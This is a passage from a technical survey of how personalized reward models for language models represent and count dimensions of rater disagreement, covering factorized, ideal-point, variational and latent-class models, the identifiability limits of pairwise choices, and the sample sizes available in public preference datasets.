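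The number of basis scores that predicts best may not equal the number of dimensions of disagreement. Bose and colleagues tried values of *B* from 2 to 50 and kept the one that predicted best on held-out data. Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 response features, such as length and the number of adverbs, so the raters could disagree along at most 13 dimensions. But the model needed 32 or more learned features to stay accurate as the raters' tastes became more varied. Perhaps the network had to combine several learned features to approximate one true feature.

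Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six basis scores, and a scree plot of their training data also bends at six. However, they used the version of PRISM with simulated labels, so this number may reflect how language models imitate raters more than how people differ.

### Uncertain weights

These three methods give every rater a single best-fitting list of weights, however many pairs the rater judged. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variational version, in which a neural network estimates a probability distribution over each rater's weights.

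The network turns each of the rater's labelled pairs into a bell curve for the rater's position in a shared space. If pair *j* gives a curve with mean μⱼ and variance σⱼ², then multiplying the curves gives a combined curve with

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_j \mu_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

The formulas apply to each coordinate of the space separately. Pairs with a smaller variance get more weight, and each added pair reduces the combined variance. For example, four pairs that each have a variance of 1 give a combined variance of 0.25.

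Each of the *K* basis scores also has a bell curve in this space. The method computes the squared distance *d*ₖ² between the rater's curve and each of these curves, taking both the means and the spreads into account. Nearer basis scores get more weight:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-d_k^2/\tau)}{\sum_{m=1}^{K}\exp(-d_m^2/\tau)}$$

The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour the nearest basis score. As in LoRe, the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Adding a new rater requires one pass through the network and no fitting.

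The method also moves predicted probabilities closer to 50% when the basis-score gaps differ. On a given pair, let *m* be the weighted average of the basis-score gaps and *v* their weighted variance. Training uses *m*/√(1 + π*v*/8) as the score gap instead of *m*. Suppose a rater has a weight of one half on each of two basis scores, whose gaps are 3 and −1. Then *m* is 1, which would normally give a 73% chance of choosing the first response. But *v* is 4, which reduces the gap to 0.62 and the chance to 65%.

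This adjustment depends on how much the basis scores disagree, not directly on the uncertainty about the rater. A rater whose thousand choices show an even mixture of two tastes gets the same adjustment as a new rater with the same weights. Uncertainty about the rater affects only the distances, and the method still produces one list of weights per rater.

*K* therefore means the same as *B* in LoRe, and there are at most *K* − 1 dimensions of disagreement. A separate loss term pushes the basis scores' bell curves apart but doesn't act on the scores themselves, so well-separated curves aren't evidence of *K* different tastes.

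### Ideal points built from prototypes

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, use ideal points for raters. They assume that the population shares *K* prototype points **p**ₖ, and that each rater's ideal point is a weighted average of them:

$$\mathbf{a}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,\mathbf{p}_k, \qquad w_{ik}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_k w_{ik}=1$$

In Model A, a neural network *f* maps both responses and ideal points into a space with *d* coordinates, and the score is again minus a squared distance:

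$$r_i(x,y) = -\|f(x,y)-f(\mathbf{a}_i)\|^2$$

Training fits *f*, the prototypes and every rater's weights together. For a new rater, Chen and colleagues keep *f* and the prototypes fixed and fit only the weights. If the rater hasn't made any choices yet, they use the average of the earlier raters' weights.

As before, raters' score gaps differ only through their ideal points, here *f*(**a**ᵢ). If *f* is linear, it only stretches, rotates or flattens the space, so *K* prototypes give at most *K* − 1 dimensions of disagreement. A neural network can also bend the space, which can produce more than *K* − 1 dimensions. Suppose two prototypes lie at −1 and 1 on a line, and *f* maps position *t* to (*t*, *t*²). Raters at −1, 0 and 1 move to (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). These points don't lie on a line, so one number per rater produces two dimensions of disagreement. The first coordinate might stand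 for length and the second for warmth, in which case raters at both ends would like warm answers more than raters in the middle do.

Model B lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so a rater could want short answers about programming and long ones about history. Each prototype becomes a function *g*ₖ of the prompt, and the score is

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\; g_k(x)\cdot f(y)$$

Bose and colleagues point out that this is a factorised reward model whose basis scores are *g*ₖ(*x*)·*f*(*y*). It therefore has at most *K* − 1 dimensions of disagreement.

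Chen and colleagues tested Model B on simulated raters who each had one of two to six interests, such as art or maths. With enough choices per rater, accuracy approached 100% as *K* reached the true number of groups. Changing *d* from 4 to 64 made little difference. So PAL can recover the number of groups when everyone belongs to exactly one, but this test doesn't show whether PAL can recover the number of dimensions in a population without groups.

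### Encoders

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Its method, variational preference learning (VPL), gives each rater a latent vector **z**. The network computes the score *r*(*x*, *y*, **z**) from the response and **z**, and can combine them in almost any way.

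A second network, the encoder, estimates **z** from a few pairs that the same rater has labelled. It combines the embeddings of these pairs and produces a bell curve for each coordinate of **z**. Training draws a value of **z** from the curves, uses it to predict another of the rater's choices, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}\sim q(\mathbf{z}\mid D_i)}\big[\log P(y^{+}\succ y^{-}\mid x,\mathbf{z})\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\mathbf{z}\mid D_i)\,\|\,p(\mathbf{z})\big)$$

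Here *D*ᵢ is the set of labelled pairs and *q* is the encoder's distribution. The first term is high when **z** helps to predict the choice. The second measures how far *q* is from *p*, a distribution shared by all raters. The encoder and the scoring network are trained together. For a new rater, the encoder estimates **z** from perhaps two to eight labelled pairs, without refitting. This is fast, but labelling more pairs may help little. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's latent vectors hardly changed as new raters supplied more examples.

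The length of **z** can be larger or smaller than the number of dimensions, so it isn't an estimate of that number. Bose and colleagues ran VPL with a **z** of 512 coordinates on data that included 20 Reddit TL;DR raters for training. After subtracting the average, the scores of 20 raters can have a rank of at most 19. The number of dimensions can exceed the length of **z** because the scoring network can transform the space nonlinearly, as PAL's Model A can.

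Some coordinates may have no effect. A coordinate adds nothing to the second term if its curve matches *p* for every rater, so training tends to drop coordinates that improve the predictions too little. When this happens to all of them, the score no longer depends on **z**, a failure called posterior collapse. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports this collapse in VPL and suggests that it happens because noisy choices and complicated texts make it hard for the encoder to learn a stable **z**, and because the scoring network can already predict many choices from the prompt and responses alone.

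To show how a working encoder behaves, the researchers also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in every pair, simulating a rater with the opposite tastes. On a simple dataset about pets, the encoder's outputs for the original and swapped choices were similar at first, then moved apart until they had opposite signs. This shows that **z** contains information about preferences, but not how many dimensions of preference it describes.

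### Latent classes

A latent-class model assumes that raters belong to a few groups and that all members of a group share one reward model. Let πₖ be the share of raters in class *k* and *r*ₖ that class's score. In a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, the probability of all of rater *i*'s choices is

$$P(D_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{n_i}\sigma\big(r_k(x_j,y_j^{+})-r_k(x_j,y_j^{-})\big)$$

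The product over a rater's choices is inside the sum over classes because a rater stays in the same class for every choice. This lets the model separate lasting differences between raters from noise. If raters could change class from one pair to the next, one person's choices would be no more alike than those of different people.

The usual fitting method, expectation–maximisation, alternates between two steps. It first uses the current reward models to calculate how likely each rater is to belong to each class. It then refits the reward models, weighting each rater's choices by those probabilities. Classifying a new rater takes only the first step. For example, suppose two equally large classes pick the longer response 88% and 12% of the time. A rater who picks it in three of four pairs has a 98% chance of belonging to the first class.

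*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* uses a stricter version that puts each rater in only the best-fitting class. It first learns a shared φ from everyone's choices and then gives each class its own weights. Its mathematical analysis identifies a trade-off in choosing *K*, because more classes make the raters within each class more alike but leave fewer choices for estimating each class's weights.

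*K* is the number of rater classes. The model treats any differences of taste within a class as noise, so fitting too few classes makes raters look less consistent than they are.

### Random slopes for named features

A random-slope model is useful when a researcher already suspects what raters disagree about. The researcher measures features *h*₁ to *h*_F of each response, such as its length and warmth, and gives each rater a score of

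$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{f=1}^{F}(\beta_f+b_{if})\,h_f(x,y), \qquad \mathbf{b}_i\sim N(0,\boldsymbol\Sigma)$$

The average rater gives feature *f* a weight of β_f, and rater *i*'s weight differs from that by *b*_if. Fitting the model estimates the average weights and the matrix **Σ**, whose diagonal contains the variance of raters' weights for each feature. A variance of zero means that all raters give the feature the same weight. If a new rater has made few choices, the model keeps their estimated weights close to the average. PReF's penalty instead pulls the weights towards zero, and a rater with zero weights would choose at random.

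The number of features with a positive variance can be larger than the number of dimensions. In the invented example, the raters' weights have a variance of 0 for accuracy, 2.5 for length and 0.625 for warmth. The covariance between length and warmth is 1.25, so **Σ** has only one nonzero eigenvalue, 3.125, and the raters differ along one dimension. A model that assumes independent departures sets this covariance to zero and would suggest two dimensions.

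In the earlier variation, where Omar's weight for warmth is −0.5, the two largest eigenvalues are 2.92 and 0.14, so the second dimension accounts for less than 5% of the variance. These percentages depend on the features' units, but the number of non-zero eigenvalues doesn't.

The method can't find disagreement about a feature that nobody measured. If raters disagree about humour and the model has no variable for it, the disagreement appears as noise or as disagreement about a related feature such as warmth. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fits a related model, a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model with separate parameters for each annotator, to mental healthcare data. The model is meant to smooth the labels while keeping the differences between annotators, so it doesn't address the number of dimensions.

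Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict a rater's tastes from traits such as age and education. If **u**ᵢ lists the traits and **e**(*x*, *y*) is the embedding of the prompt and response, the score is

$$r_i(x,y) = \mathbf{u}_i^{\top}\boldsymbol\Theta\,\mathbf{e}(x,y)$$

With 20 traits and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the matrix **Θ** has 81,920 entries. If its rank is 3, the product of two smaller matrices with 12,348 entries in total can reproduce it. A new rater only has to report their traits, not label any pairs. But two people with the same traits always get the same scores, so the rank of **Θ** does not measure differences of taste between them.

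### Classes and dimensions

The number of classes needed to describe a group of raters can differ from the number of dimensions needed. Suppose there are three classes, with weights for length and warmth of (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). These points don't lie on one line, so describing them exactly takes two dimensions, even though no rater lies between the classes. In general, *K* classes need at most *K* − 1 dimensions, and fewer if three or more of the classes lie on one line. Three classes that differ only in their weights for length lie on one line, so they need one dimension.

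Conversely, a model may need many classes to represent one continuous dimension. Suppose raters are spread evenly along a line, with score gaps from −3 to 3 in favour of the longer of two responses. Their chances of choosing it range from 5% to 95%. The model assigns the same chance to every member of a class, so a class can span only ten percentage points if its prediction must be within five points of each member's true chance. The full range is slightly more than 90 points, so the model needs ten classes. Three classes might predict best with little data and eight with more, although the population contains no groups.

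To tell whether raters form groups or a continuous spread, a researcher can look for gaps between their estimated positions, but noise can hide these gaps. Even if the two responses in every pair differ by one unit of length and in nothing else, estimating a rater's weight for length from *n* choices gives a standard error of at least about 2/√*n*. For the median PRISM rater, with 19 choices, that is at least about 0.46, so noise would largely hide the gap between two groups whose weights differ by 1.

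PAL and LoRe can represent both raters who fall into distinct classes and raters who are spread between them. A rater with all their weight on one prototype or basis score belongs to a class, and a rater whose weight is split lies between classes. Chen and colleagues simulated both cases, placing raters either exactly at the prototypes or between them. With enough choices per rater, the fitted weights could therefore give some evidence of whether real raters form groups.

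### Which models can count dimensions

The table compares the families. All except the trait-based model need several choices from the same rater, with an identifier that links them.

| Family | What it assumes about raters | What else it needs | What its number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF and reward-feature models | Scores are weighted sums of *B* basis scores | For PReF, several raters on the same pairs | At most *B* dimensions |
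| LoRe | The same, but weights are non-negative and sum to one | An embedding of each response | At most *B* − 1 dimensions |
| Variational reward factorisation | The same as LoRe, with an uncertain position for each rater | A set of labelled pairs for the encoder | At most *K* − 1 dimensions |
| PAL, Model A | Ideal points come from averages of *K* prototypes | An embedding of each response | At most *K* − 1 dimensions if *f* is linear, otherwise up to *d* |
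| PAL, Model B | Ideal points also depend on the prompt | Embeddings of prompts and responses | At most *K* − 1 dimensions |
| VPL | A latent vector describes each rater's tastes | A set of labelled pairs for the encoder | Size of the latent vector, not a count of dimensions |
| Latent classes | Members of a class share all their preferences | Enough raters in each class | *K* groups, with at most *K* − 1 dimensions |
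| Random slopes | Weights for named features vary around an average | Measurements of those features | A variance per feature; the rank of **Σ** counts dimensions among them |
| Trait-based model | Measured traits determine tastes | Traits of every rater | An upper limit on dimensions linked to those traits |

A factorised model with unrestricted weights is the best candidate for counting dimensions, because researchers don't have to name the features first. They could add basis scores until predictions of held-out choices stop improving, compute every rater's scores for the same responses, and subtract the average across raters. The number of dimensions is then the number of directions in which the remaining scores vary more than noise would explain. A linear ideal-point model would allow the same calculation. A random-slope model with a full matrix **Σ** can only count dimensions among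 the features the researcher chose.

The calculation can also be applied to scores from VPL, but differences in their scale can look like differences of taste. Poddar and colleagues found that the scores for some values of **z** were far larger than for others. For reinforcement learning, they replaced each score with the average probability that the response would beat others, which puts all raters on a scale from 0 to 1.

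All these counts rely on the choices being informative enough to determine the scores. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* proves that, under certain conditions, φ can be recovered up to a rotation from enough data. One condition is that raters' weights spread out in every direction, and the proof assumes the number of directions is known. Shenfeld and colleagues add that most available datasets have too little overlap between raters, which makes learning the basis scores ill-posed.

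## Mathematical limits on what pairwise choices reveal about disagreement

Some facts about disagreement cannot be learned from pairwise choices, however many are collected, because two different populations can produce the same data. Suppose half the raters in one population prefer the longer of two responses with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. In a second population, everyone prefers the longer response with probability 0.5. Both populations split 50–50 on every pair, so one label from each of a million anonymous raters would not distinguish them.

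Two answers from each rater are enough to distinguish the two populations. In the first population, a rater who likes length picks the longer response in both pairs with probability 0.81, and a rater who dislikes length does so with probability 0.01, so the average is 0.41. For coin-flippers, the probability is 0.25. Both answers must come from the same rater, because two different raters both pick the longer response with probability 0.25 in either population.

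### Covariance between one rater's answers

Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the probability that rater *i* picks the first response in pair *j*. Let *Y*ⱼ be 1 if a randomly chosen rater picks it and 0 otherwise. If a rater's answers are independent of one another once we know who the rater is, then for two different pairs *j* and *k*

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_j, Y_k) = \mathrm{Cov}_i(p_{ij},\, p_{ik})$$

For a given rater, the expected product of the two answers is *p*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢₖ. Averaging this product over raters and subtracting the product of the two average answers removes each rater's noise and leaves the covariance of the probabilities. In the example, the covariance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 for the divided population and zero for the coin-flippers.

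Covariances also distinguish one dimension from two. Suppose warmth divides the raters as well, again with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The people who like long responses may be the same ones who like warm responses, or the two tastes may be independent. In these two cases, the covariances between answers about length and answers about warmth are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.16 & 0.16\\ 0.16 & 0.16\end{pmatrix}\ \text{(one dimension)},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0.16 & 0\\ 0 & 0.16\end{pmatrix}\ \text{(two dimensions)}$$

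The first matrix has rank 1 and the second has rank 2. They differ only in the off-diagonal entries, which we can estimate only from raters who judged both kinds of pair. If each rater judged only length or only warmth, we couldn't tell the two cases apart, even if we knew who made each choice.

The ranks match the number of dimensions here because each taste takes only two values. With more varied raters, the rank can exceed the number of dimensions, because the distance of a choice probability from 50% isn't proportional to the score gap. For both Ruth and Omar, the score gap for warmth is half the gap for length. But the distance from 50% is 0.61 times as large for warmth as for length in Ruth's case, and 0.53 times as large in Omar's. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, call this effect rank inflation. It is a reason to fit a model of the score gaps instead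 of counting directions in the raw answers.

Counting classes of raters takes more answers from each person than detecting disagreement does. Suppose that in a third population 32% of raters always pick the longer response, 32% always pick the shorter one and 36% flip a coin. A rater's two answers both favour length with probability 0.41, as in the population with two classes. Three answers per rater don't distinguish these populations either. With four, a rater's answers split two against two 5% of the time if there are two classes and 13.5% of the time if there are three. In general, *n* answers per rater to pairs of one kind determine only the averages across raters of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*ⁿ.

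### Pooled choices and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how an ordinary reward model merges conflicting tastes into one score. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or passing mood. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs from a finite set *A* of responses, and scores that can take any value. The fitted scores then rank the responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating a response drawn from the set:

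$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}p(a,b)$$

The proof looks at the minimum of the loss, where its derivative with respect to each fitted score *û*(*a*) is zero. This requires

$$\sum_{b}p(a,b)=\sum_b\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big)+c\,\hat u(a)$$

The positive constant *c* comes from a penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a minimum exists. The left side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of responses. The right side is the same increasing function of *û*(*a*) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

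This ranking can differ from the ranking by raters' average score, which we have to subtract before counting dimensions of disagreement. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups who judge short, medium and long summaries. One group's scores are 0, 1 and 4, another's are 4, 1 and 0, and the third's are 0, 1 and 0. The medium summary has the lowest average, 1 against 1.33 for the others. Yet it beats each of them in 50.3% of comparisons, so pooled learning ranks it first. The rankings differ because increasing the gap between two scores from 1 to 4 only raises the probability of choosing the higher-scored summary from 73% to 98%.

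Shirali and colleagues also prove that no method can learn the ranking by average score from anonymous choices alone. Another drawback of the Borda ranking is that it depends on which responses people compare. When the researchers varied how often each answer option appeared, the order of the options changed in 306 of 1,519 Pew survey questions, and the top option changed in 136. They calculated this from scores estimated for political groups and did not run a new survey.

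Standard estimators also cannot recover the variance of raters' score gaps without rater identities. With two labels from the same person, Shirali and colleagues estimate it by dividing the covariance of the answers by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average gap. In the opening example, this gives 0.16/0.25² = 2.56, but the true variance is 4.83. The formula detects disagreement but can badly understate it when tastes are strong, because the curve flattens for large gaps.

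More repeats can recover the average itself. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, use the fact that a score gap is an infinite sum:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

If a rater answers the same question *d* times, the answers give an unbiased estimate of the first *d* terms. When scores are bounded, the missing terms shrink exponentially as *d* grows. The number of repeats needed therefore grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference between two average scores. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate.

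### Choosing among three responses

Pooled choices reveal more if raters pick the best of three responses instead of two. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) assume that each rater's score is a weighted sum of known response features and that the distribution of weights across the population is unknown. If half the raters have weights **w** and the other half have −**w**, every pair splits 50–50 whatever **w** is, so even infinitely many raters can't reveal the distribution if each makes only one binary choice.

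When raters compare three responses at a time, their choices can reveal the distribution of the weights they place on the responses' features, by a theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari. For the theorem to apply, the features must vary freely in every direction around zero, and raters' weights must be unrelated to the responses they see. The distribution of weights must also have thin enough tails for its moments (the averages of the weights, their squares and so on) to determine it.

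Three responses of length 1, 0 and −1 show why this works. Raters who like length as strongly as in the opening example pick the longest 89% of the time, the middle one 10% and the shortest 1%. If half the population has this taste and half has the opposite, the pooled shares are 45%, 10% and 45%, whereas raters choosing at random would pick each response a third of the time.

The general argument expands the choice probabilities around the point where all responses have the same features. Each term of the expansion contains a moment of the weights. For pairs, the logistic curve is symmetrical around 50%, so the even terms vanish, including the one that contains the variance. When a response is compared with two identical alternatives, the probability of choosing it is σ(*t* − log 2), where *t* is its score advantage over each of them. This curve isn't symmetrical around *t* = 0, so the variance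 term remains.

Extra assumptions can sometimes replace the third response. Suppose we know that everyone gives accuracy a weight of 2, as the four invented raters do. If the longer response is also one unit more accurate, 72% of raters pick it when half like length and half dislike it as before, compared with 88% when nobody cares about length. But telling these two cases apart relies on raters' noise following the logistic curve exactly, since a different kind of noise could also lower the figure to 72%.

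*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar result for a model in which the scores of *n* responses follow a joint normal distribution. Pairwise choices supply *n*(*n* − 1)/2 probabilities, but the means and covariances contain *n* − 2 more unknowns than that, even after the origin and scale are fixed. The paper proves that best-of-three choices are necessary and sufficient to recover these unknowns.

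Neither theorem distinguishes lasting tastes from temporary ones. Raters whose taste for length reversed at random every morning would also produce pooled shares of 45%, 10% and 45%. To rule this out, we still need to ask the same raters again on another day.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated users who each made one choice between phrases describing personality traits. Two of the three groups of users had exactly opposite tastes. The clustering method predicted these two groups' choices with 51.5% and 55% accuracy when it learned from pairs, and 58.4% for both when it learned from triples. Models trained with the true group labels reached about 76% and 77%, so adding a third response closed only a modest part of the gap. Accuracy for the third group was slightly lower with triples than with pairs.

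Many binary choices from one rater also identify that rater's weights. Chidambaram and colleagues show that if the choice probabilities are known, each pair gives one linear equation in the weights, so identifying them requires at least as many suitably different pairs as features. For a text embedding with 4,096 numbers, no rater could judge enough pairs. Six shared basis scores would require six pairs, plus more to average out the noise.

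### Ties hidden by forced choice

A 50–50 split can also occur when no rater has a preference but all of them must choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, code a preference for the first response as 1, a preference for the second as −1 and no preference as 0. They assume that a rater with no preference picks either response with equal probability when forced to choose.

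For any pair, let μ be the average answer, let τ be the variance between raters' expected answers, and let α be the share of answers that would be 0 if raters were free to give them. Anonymous forced choices determine μ. The other two can take any non-negative values that satisfy

$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

If a rater has no preference with probability *a*, their expected answer lies between −(1 − *a*) and 1 − *a*. Averaging over raters gives both limits. To show that every combination within the limits is possible, Saravanan and colleagues mix a population of identical raters with one in which each person always prefers the first response, always prefers the second or never has a preference. An even split can therefore come from pure noise (τ and α both 0), a permanent division into two camps (τ = 1) or complete indifference (α = 1).

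If the same rater answers the same question twice, the covariance of the two answers equals τ. Equivalently, the rate at which two different raters disagree exceeds the rate at which one rater's own answers differ by τ/2. In the opening example, these rates are 50% and 18%, so τ is 0.64. (This is four times the earlier covariance because answers are now coded as 1 and −1.) Repeating questions can't reveal α, because indifferent and undecided raters both pick either answer with equal probability, but adding a "no preference" button can.

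Suppose we want to know whether τ and α for one pair are above chosen thresholds, with a 5% risk of error, and each value is at least 0.1 from its threshold. The bounds guarantee that about 15,300 repeated labels, 61,300 single labels and 960 labels with a tie option are enough. These numbers are pessimistic. In simulations, 512 single labels and at most 64 of each other kind were enough to classify pairs reliably.

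No preference dataset has that many labels on one pair, but averages over many pairs are much easier to estimate. If one rater answers each of 1,000 pairs twice and another rater answers each once, the average difference between the two disagreement rates has a standard error of at most 0.032, compared with a difference of 0.32 in the example. The method assumes that raters judge each pair anew the second time. If they remembered and repeated their first answer, the estimate of τ would be too high.

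Raters can differ consistently without differing in taste. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a choice as the score gap multiplied by the rater's attention, plus a default tendency to pick one answer. For any scores and levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the observed choice probabilities exactly, because the defaults can account for whatever the scores don't explain. A rater who picks long answers without reading them can therefore make the same choices as one who enjoys reading them. Showing the responses in random order cancels out a habit of picking the first one, but not a habit of picking the longer one.

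### Sample sizes for low-rank models

If the table of scores has low rank, choices by one rater help to predict another's. *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2014) gave an early guarantee for recovering such a table from pairwise choices. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, then showed how much data it takes. For *d*₁ raters, *d*₂ responses and rank *r*, the number of choices per rater must be at least about

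$$r\left(1+\frac{d_2}{d_1}\right)$$

and about log²(*d*₁ + *d*₂) times as many are enough. With 1,000 raters, 1,000 responses and rank 3, the minimum is about six choices each. The basis scores and weights contain *r*(*d*₁ + *d*₂) numbers, while each choice supplies at most one bit of information, which explains the form of the lower limit. The upper one holds because there are few low-rank tables compared with all possible tables, so one that fits enough randomly chosen comparisons will nearly fit the rest.

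The theorem guarantees accurate predictions but not the correct rank, because a table with three strong dimensions and a weak fourth predicts almost the same choices as a table with only the first three. Park and colleagues also require that no rater–response combination appears much more often than others. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) assumes that every rater compares random pairs from one shared set of responses, with similar numbers of pairs per rater. Huang and Gu assume that every cell of the table is equally likely to be observed.

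*Low Rank for Rank* (2026), which ranks language models on different tasks, also assumes near-uniform sampling, a fixed rank and incoherence. Incoherence means that no dimension depends on just a few rows or columns of the table. A dispute that arose in only three of 10,000 pairs would violate this assumption, and random sampling would probably miss most of the answers about those pairs.

Models that compute basis scores from text don't need several raters to judge every response. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* divides the error of such a model into two parts. Choices by all raters reduce the error in the basis scores, but only a rater's own choices reduce the error in that rater's weights. With *k* basis scores and *n* choices from a rater, the loss from error in the weights is at least proportional to √(*k*/*n*), regardless of how many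 other raters there are. Halving this minimum loss requires four times as many choices from the same rater.

The proof requires weights to spread out in every direction. A second dimension as weak as the one in the earlier variation on the invented raters barely meets this condition, so the theorem helps little in deciding whether such a dimension exists. For the model that predicts tastes from traits, Lee and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to √((*d*ₓ + *d*_φ)*r*/*n*), where *d*ₓ is the number of traits, *d*_φ the length of the embedding and *n* the total number of choices. With this model, one choice per rater can be enough because traits link different people.

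Ideal-point models can need far more comparisons from each rater. *One for All* (2022) gives conditions for recovering both the ideal points and a shared measure of distance, which sets how much each direction in the space matters. The conditions depend on the number and arrangement of the items and on the number of comparisons per rater. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, show that in a *d*-dimensional space, far fewer than *d* comparisons per rater generally reveal nothing about that measure, even with infinitely many raters. Each ideal point has *d* free coordinates, so it can be placed to fit the rater's few answers under any measure of distance. If the items have a low-dimensional structure, however, each rater can contribute information about part of the space.

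### Testing the datasets

The table applies Park and colleagues' lower limit to the main datasets, treating each response as a separate column and ignoring its text. For MultiPref, all responses are assumed to be different. For Community Alignment, the table counts only the four responses to each of the 2,582 prompts shared by at least ten raters. The limit leaves out an unknown constant, so the comparison is rough.

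| Dataset | Minimum choices per rater for rank *r* | Choices available |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | No number is enough, as raters share no responses | Median 19 |
| Community Alignment | About 4*r* | Median 67, including unshared prompts |
| MultiPref | About 93*r* | About 184 |
| HelpSteer2 | Not applicable, as the main release doesn't link a rater's choices | Roughly 35 pairs, unlinked |
| Reddit TL;DR | Very high, as most pairs have one rater | About 4,000 |
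| PersonalLLM | No recovery needed, as the table is complete | All responses scored |

MultiPref barely reaches the minimum for rank 2, while Community Alignment exceeds the minimum for a rank of ten or more. Neither dataset comes close to the number that guarantees recovery, which is about 90 times the minimum. Only PersonalLLM, with its ten reward models, allows a direct calculation of the rank.

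The datasets look more adequate when the model reads the text. In LoRe, for example, each basis score has 4,096 unknowns. PRISM's roughly 28,500 choices provide about seven choices per unknown with one basis score, but barely more than one with six. Reddit TL;DR has about 160,000 choices and Community Alignment about 240,000, so both give a much better chance of learning several basis scores. The error in a Reddit rater's weights should be roughly an eighth of that for a typical Community Alignment rater, by the square-root rule, but 40 Reddit raters are too few to represent a wide range of tastes.

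PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts instead of being randomly assigned them, so the responses they judged depended partly on who they were. If people who like long answers mostly ask about history, a difference between topics may appear in a model as a difference between raters. The shared prompts in Community Alignment reduce this risk.

Large public datasets can still have too few choices per person. Aiyer and Shao point out that the January 2024 data from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models, contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, which is enough to show that lasting disagreement exists but too few to place a typical user on several dimensions.

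## Repeated labels and the stability of disagreement

Before fitting any dimensions, a researcher can count how often raters disagreed about the same pair. Zhang and colleagues did this in *Diverging Preferences*, using the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

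Noise alone can produce shares this large. Four raters with identical tastes who each pick the better response 88% of the time will split on about 40% of pairs.

### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging examples from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new examples from each dataset, often giving one example several causes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The last column of the table gives judgements based on the description of each cause. Zhang and colleagues didn't test these judgements.

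| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Could it form a stable dimension? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% | Unlikely |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Yes |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% | Yes |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Perhaps within one kind of writing |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% | Yes |
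| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% | Yes |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Perhaps |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Yes |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | Perhaps, if raters differ over tone |
| Errors | False statements and broken outputs | 14% | 24% | Only as a difference in care or knowledge |

A cause of disagreement can form a dimension if it leads the same rater to take the same side on many pairs. For example, someone who likes short answers can prefer them on any topic. Ambiguous prompts are less likely to produce such a consistent pattern. In one HelpSteer2 example, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server, and the other is written as if it came from the server. Knowing how a rater read that request is little help in predicting how they would read an ambiguous question about gardening.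 Errors can also divide raters with identical tastes, because one rater notices a false statement and another misses it.

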